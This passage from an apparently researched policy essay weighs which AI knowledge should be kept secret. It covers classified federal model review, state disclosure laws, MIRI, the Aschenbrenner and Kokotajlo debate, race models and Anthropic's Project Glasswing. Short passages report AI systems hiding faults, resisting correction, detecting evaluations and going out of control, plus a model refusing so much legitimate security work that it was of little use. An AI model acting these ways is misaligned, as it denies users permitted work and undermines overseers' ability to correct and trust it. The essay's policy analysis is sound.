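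When the government refused to release its AI framework records, it had to supply an index of them, which is outsiders' only measure of what it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, which total 60 pages. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

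The government withheld the framework itself partly under an exemption that protects only properly classified information. If the official's remark in August meant that the framework was unclassified, either someone classified at least part of it later or the government claimed an exemption that doesn't apply. Only a court that read the document could settle this.

### The NSA and the models that were held back

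The NSA's formal role in the scheme is public because the order names its director as the person who decides which models are covered. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The agency's actual influence may be larger. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he didn't name them or give reasons.

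Three models already fit part of that description. In June, the government had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 withdrawn and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. VandeHei's report adds little to the public record if he meant these three models, but if he meant others, the government has stopped models that the public doesn't know about.

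In the second case, the reasons would matter more to safety research than the models' names. A model that testers rejected presumably did something they considered dangerous. Other developers may be building models with the same fault and could check for it if they knew what it was. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

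### Critics and defenders of the secrecy

Few people object to keeping the tests classified, because publishing them could help rivals and attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

The dispute is mainly about the rest of the process. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none to "hide how the program works". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), which quotes him, reports that the government defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was still changing. Ongoing changes would justify a short delay, but that defence is harder to maintain four months after the government called the framework complete.

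VandeHei defends the NSA's approach as "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models. That is a fair argument for involving the NSA, but not for keeping the rules from developers outside the scheme. VandeHei himself wrote that the reason for hiding them was not entirely clear.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter praised the aim of making AI safer and objected only to the confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

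The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is much more hostile. It argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. It also warns that a president could secretly favour one company, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. The Center, a liberal organisation, offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, its point about pressure is persuasive, since OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" but complied.

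A group of senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that American companies might make their models too cautious if they could not see what the government wanted. The letter mentions a model that refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating and responding to computer break-ins. Secret safety rules could therefore hold back defenders, although some of these refusals may come from the companies' own safeguards.

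Secrecy also makes it unclear whether foreign institutes can test models before release. In the Center's article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign institutes would lose the chance to find faults before release, and they might not learn why they were denied access.

Officials could publish much of this without revealing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the dangerous test material classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether their models are under review.

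### What state laws require

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the passage of the law quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The federal government, by contrast, classifies the threshold at which its own review begins.

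Twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish such policies had already done so by December 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve policies described safeguards for released models, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies mostly cover what a company intends to do if it finds a problem, and include much less about what it has found.

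SB 53 goes a little further by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This second requirement is one of the few legal duties to disclose anything about models that outsiders cannot yet examine, but the public can't obtain those summaries through a records request. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

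New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, an article by The Paypers from November 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days for an incident report. A first violation of the New York law can cost a developer up to $1 million.

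Neither law requires a company to publish its safety research. A developer that discovered a much better way to detect deception in AI models could comply with both without ever telling anyone how the method works.

### A nonprofit that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no product to protect, but in November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Most research organisations publish their results by default.

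MIRI wanted to understand the principles behind capable reasoning well enough to build AI that people could trust. It withheld research partly because that understanding might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. Soares also thought that researchers would explore ideas more freely if they did not have to worry about whether each one was safe to publish. Explaining early ideas to outsiders also took time that the institute preferred to spend on research.

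In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had made limited progress. MIRI's leaders were no longer hopeful enough about the work to keep it as their main effort, and the institute later turned mostly to policy and public communication.

Nobody knows what MIRI's small team would have achieved if it had published. Outsiders might have noticed a mistake or supplied a missing idea, as Williamson wished somebody would for his key exchange at GCHQ. But MIRI had chosen an exceptionally hard problem, and researchers who published everything had not solved it either.

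MIRI continued to publish some of its more theoretical work during those years, but this work is a poor comparison for the research it withheld, because different people did it and they studied different questions. MIRI presumably also kept secret the research it considered most promising or most dangerous, so the two groups of projects would have differed even without the policy.

Outsiders can't check MIRI's assessment of its own results because most of those results remain private. If other researchers could see the failures, they might find something useful in them or at least avoid repeating them. The policy probably denies them these benefits, whether or not secrecy slowed MIRI itself.

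### How to measure what is withheld

A company could reveal how much of its research is unpublished without revealing the research itself. An independent auditor with access to its internal safety reports could draw 100 at random from those at least a year old and count how many the company had published. If it had published 30, the share published among all such reports would probably be between about 21 and 39 percent. The auditor could also record why each of the other 70 stayed private, to distinguish deliberate withholding from lack of time.

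When companies release a model, they could also state the date their staff began using it. Outsiders could then measure how long models are used internally before release, and whether that period is growing, without learning how the models work.

The government already releases yearly counts of its patent secrecy orders without revealing the inventions. A similar table for AI could show how many models officials reviewed, delayed and rejected, with a broad reason for each decision. It would also show whether the "several" models in VandeHei's report include any the public doesn't know about.

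Even a complete count of withheld research would miss some of the loss. It would give a minor bug fix the same weight as a method that every developer needs, and omit projects that researchers never started because they did not expect to be able to publish. Companies might also respond to an audit by writing fewer internal reports, so an auditor would need to interview staff as well as count documents.

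## Which AI knowledge does the evidence support keeping secret?

The evidence supports keeping model weights and attack methods that work secret, and publishing most safety techniques and incident reports. Algorithmic insights are the hardest case. Two former OpenAI employees have made the main arguments about how much frontier AI research to hide, and they disagree about what a secret lead is good for.

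### The argument for a protected lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, argued for tight secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work as well as people can, and the superintelligence he expects to follow it. The argument has five steps:

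1. Superintelligence would be decisive in military competition between states.
2. American companies are ahead, and their algorithmic insights could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.
3. China can steal those insights, and later the weights, because the companies' security is poor.
4. A lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, for example by spending an extra six months on alignment research. A lead of one or two months would not.
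5. The companies can keep their secrets if they accept strict controls and government help.

Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at each company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, few enough for the company to vet and monitor. He points out that trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour. He answers the objection that security slows research by saying that progress at 90 percent of the current speed is better than losing the whole advantage to theft.

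His warning about theft has held up well. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But his main historical example, the American graphite measurement, is weaker than he thought, because Germany lacked pure enough material anyway.

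The fourth step is the most doubtful. The best open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind, so the lead he wanted to protect is already much shorter than a year. Even if leaks are partly to blame, a well-guarded lead over China would not give any one company time to spend on safety. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. A company that stopped for six months to do alignment research would fall behind an American competitor. Strict security would also slow safety work, as *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues.

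In his latest statement, a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligence in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He expects 2027 to bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. If so, a four-month lead would contain a year of progress. That would make the lead more valuable to an army, but people would still have only four months to check the models. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest, since Anthropic was his fund's largest private investment.

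Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, makes a stricter version of the argument. He said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. If all the American companies paused together, none would fall behind another, but they could still fall behind foreign developers, as in the pause on code-breaking research.

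### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the opposing case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay for the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit he leads. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months because it fears public anger, competitors and government intervention. During that time, the company would use the AGI to automate its own research. He guesses that companies already wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability.

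During that time, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak the secret.

Kokotajlo argues that an AI system with certain faults in its goals would hide them or resist correction. One such fault could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to computers. He thinks a hurried project would probably produce several such faults, so he expects the group to build a dangerous system that it believes is safe. If the system worked as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

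He used to think that openness would intensify the race and help whoever cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that China will find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which a company keeps its weights secret but publishes its best test scores and its reasons for believing the system is safe. Employees could criticise those reasons in public, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company uses internally. He estimates that such measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

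Giving 10,000 people access would also create many opportunities for distillation, which restricting a model largely prevents. Monitoring would help, but rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A few hundred researchers would be easier to monitor and would still far outnumber the insiders Kokotajlo describes. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same small group would make the final decisions, so outside critics could find a fault and still be unable to get it fixed.

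On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo repeated his call for transparency to a Senate subcommittee. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents in which its AI agents went out of control, and had allowed METR on its premises for six days. He also proposed cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from around half to, for example, 10 percent.

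Both men want to protect the weights. They disagree mainly about whether a small, closed group can find its own mistakes. Sandia's engineers and IBM's cipher designers did, but they could define the danger and test their solution. AI alignment has no comparable test, and Kokotajlo points out that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. The historical evidence favours Kokotajlo on this question, although only by analogy.

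### What race models predict

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo also make different assumptions about how rivals react to one another's progress. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a well-known mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It makes four main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins.
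- Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.5, and both know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose full safety, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and would prefer that to the leader's safe victory, which it values at only 0.5. The leader therefore has to reduce its own safety to 0.4, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking. The rival could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, and it values the leader's victory at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The leader wins, but its safety level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

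More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller visible lead therefore means greater risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model for two teams with e = 0.5.

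| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | Capabilities between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, including its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 78% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, and total ignorance is indeed the safest condition in both columns. But a company can hardly avoid knowing its own progress, so it can only decide whether its rivals know too. Neither choice is always safer in the model. In this example, openness is safer when cutting corners can easily make up for lower capability, and secrecy is slightly safer when capabilities may differ widely.

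Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager explained why the answer varies in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In their model, a lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. Teams that learn they are far apart can put more into safety, while teams that learn they are close have to give up safety to compete. The first effect can be larger, so disclosure sometimes reduces overall risk. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

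The leading American companies have made similar progress, so the models offer some support for hiding it. But these companies already know roughly where their competitors stand, because they test one another's products and hire one another's staff. The models also leave out theft and outside reviewers, so they can't show whether the security Aschenbrenner advocates or the openness Kokotajlo advocates would prevent more disasters.

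### Comparing seven kinds of knowledge

The table applies the evidence to seven kinds of AI knowledge. "Analogy" marks estimates based on evidence from other fields. The lead times apply only if nobody steals the secret.

| Knowledge | Likely lead time | Follow-on work lost | Value of outside checking | Resulting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 4 to 14 months | Some, mainly research on a model's inner workings | High, but mostly possible without a copy | Strong for secrecy |
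| Algorithmic insights | 4 to 14 months | About a third (analogy: patents) | Moderate | For brief secrecy by companies |
| Methods of attack | Weeks to years | Little, if those who can repair the flaw have the details (analogy: contractors) | High among those who can repair it | For secrecy until a repair is in use |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | A few months | Unmeasured | High | For publishing scores but withholding tasks and records of attacks |
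| Safety techniques | Unmeasured, up to 16 years in one case (analogy: ciphers) | About a third (analogy: patents) | High (analogy: reactors and ciphers) | For publication, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | None if the victim speaks out; otherwise unknown | High (analogy: reactors) | Very high (analogy: reactors) | For prompt publication |
| The fact that a capability exists | Weeks to months | Little, apart from preparing defences | Moderate | Against lasting secrecy |

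Model weights have the strongest case for secrecy because anyone who steals them gets a finished model, while outsiders can study most of the model's behaviour without them. Researchers who need the weights could work on the company's own computers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at leading companies told him that China had probably already penetrated those companies. Even if protection fails against China, it may still stop criminals, who have far fewer resources.

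Algorithmic insights are much harder to contain. RAND notes that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company can't lock them in one place. Aschenbrenner compares keeping 90 percent of the current speed with losing everything, which assumes that theft is immediate and complete. At the illustrative rates used earlier for a fast-moving field, preventing every leak would extend the average lead from four months to six. If security slowed research by 10 percent while rivals continued at full speed, the slowdown would cancel that two-month gain after 20 months.

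A company can reasonably keep a new training method to itself for a few months. The case for government-enforced secrecy is weaker, since security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers to protect a lead that might last less than a year. One exception would be an insight that let people with little computing power build a dangerous model, because criminals might not discover it for years.

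Whether to keep a method of attack secret depends mainly on whether anyone can repair the weakness it exploits. Secrecy is useful while developers write a software fix and users install it, but less so as AI makes rediscovery easier. Some dangers have no quick remedy, and Shevlane and Dafoe's work suggests that publishing those methods would mostly help attackers. A working recipe for a pathogen might therefore need to stay secret indefinitely.

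A company can split its test results, as in the earlier example of a hacking test, by publishing the scores and thresholds but restricting access to the tasks and attack records. The scores and thresholds help outsiders judge the company's decisions and help other developers check their own models. A high score also encourages rivals, but they could soon get a similar score from their own tests.

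Most safety techniques should be public, because other developers can't use techniques they don't know about, as the FEAL case showed. The exceptions are techniques that greatly improve a model's general performance and details that would help attackers evade a safeguard.

The argument for publishing incident reports relies heavily on examples from nuclear power, especially the Leningrad accident. Nobody told Chernobyl's operators what had really caused it. The OpenAI incidents that Kokotajlo described to the Senate are more direct evidence that outsiders can struggle to learn what happened. A company can briefly withhold a detail that attackers could reuse and still publish what the model did, how staff noticed and which safeguards failed.

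Revealing that a capability exists can help rivals, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. In the earlier example of a fast field, a hint that doubled the rate of rediscovery would cut the average remaining lead from 4 months to 2.4. That loss is short compared with the years some defenders need to prepare, as they do for the encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. In that case, the US government told people to replace vulnerable systems while the companies withheld their methods. The evidence supports an approach close to this one.

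### Rules that limit the damage

A secrecy regime should cover specific items, such as a file of weights or a working attack, and leave the surrounding subject open. A rule against all research on breaking encryption with AI, for example, would also stop useful tests like the one on HAWK. A useful model is the standard Congress adopted for nuclear security in 1980, which requires that harm "could reasonably be expected".

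Secrecy should end on a fixed date unless someone outside the agency or company keeping the secret approves an extension. The one-year term of US patent secrecy orders has little effect because the agencies that want the orders can renew them. The mass release of 1945 worked better because agencies had to justify any exceptions.

The lead-time formula can give a rough date for ending secrecy. If officials want secrecy to end when the chance that nobody else has the result falls to 10 percent, they would wait about nine months in the fast field and nearly six years in the slow one, using the illustrative rates from earlier. Secrecy should end sooner if an outsider publishes the same result, though GCHQ kept its work secret even after RSA was published.

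People also need to be able to appeal to somebody other than the official who imposed the restriction. Petitions to lift patent secrecy orders don't provide this because a defence agency decides them. Both researchers who lose access to their own work and the company that employs them should be able to appeal. A government that asks for an informal pause, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026, should put the request in writing with an end date so that the people affected can challenge it.

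The evidence on wartime contractors tentatively suggests that approved outsiders should be able to study the secret. They should include academics and small developers as well as large companies, and some reviewers whose jobs and funding don't depend on whoever holds the secret. Each extra person makes a leak more likely, so reviewers may have to be limited to different parts of it.

Finally, the defence should come out before the attack, as it does under a software embargo. If no repair is ready by the publication date, publishing a warning may be safer than publishing the full method, but someone independent should check whether the holder of the secret has made a serious effort to produce a repair.

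### Project Glasswing as a test

Anthropic tried something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and offered it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations would get access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

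For many flaws that developers had not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew at the time. Similar hashes would have prevented doubts about whether anyone had altered GCHQ's papers on public-key cryptography.

According to Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026), the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be serious.

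Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work.

| 2026 | Flaws reported by the model in open-source software | Recorded repairs |
|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 75, counting serious flaws only |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

The later figures come from two publications by the security company VulnCheck, its September analysis (2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November, Anthropic had made only 19 percent of the findings public. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates, but we can't calculate a rediscovery rate from them because some of them may be repeated entries for a flaw that only Anthropic had found.

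The count of repairs understates the whole programme's total. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Anthropic also says that some open-source developers fix flaws without announcing them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to hide unrepaired flaws, but the secrecy makes its results difficult to check.

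The restriction gave defenders about four months before GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building one kind of attack. Large companies with their own security staff could use that time, but many open-source maintainers could not, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to write fixes. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported giving the software industry time to prepare. The Firefox fixes suggest he was right for organisations that could act, though nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented.

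Anthropic's own figures suggest that having enough people to fix flaws mattered more than exclusive access. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic says this was because the customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

Glasswing followed some of the rules for a secrecy regime better than others. Its scope was narrow in that Anthropic withheld only one model, but that model could do much more than find software flaws, and the restriction kept the public from those other uses too. Anthropic set no end date, making wider release of such models depend on better safeguards. Anthropic also decided for itself who got access. Its usual 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws gave developers time to fix them before the details were published.

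ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the company later let partners share their findings publicly, despite earlier confidentiality agreements. In June it invited about 150 more organisations to join the programme, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it set up three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

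Providing more help with repairs while a model is still restricted would be the clearest improvement. In a separate pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. That spares volunteers much of the sorting, but they still need time, money or tested patches to fix the flaws before another model finds them.
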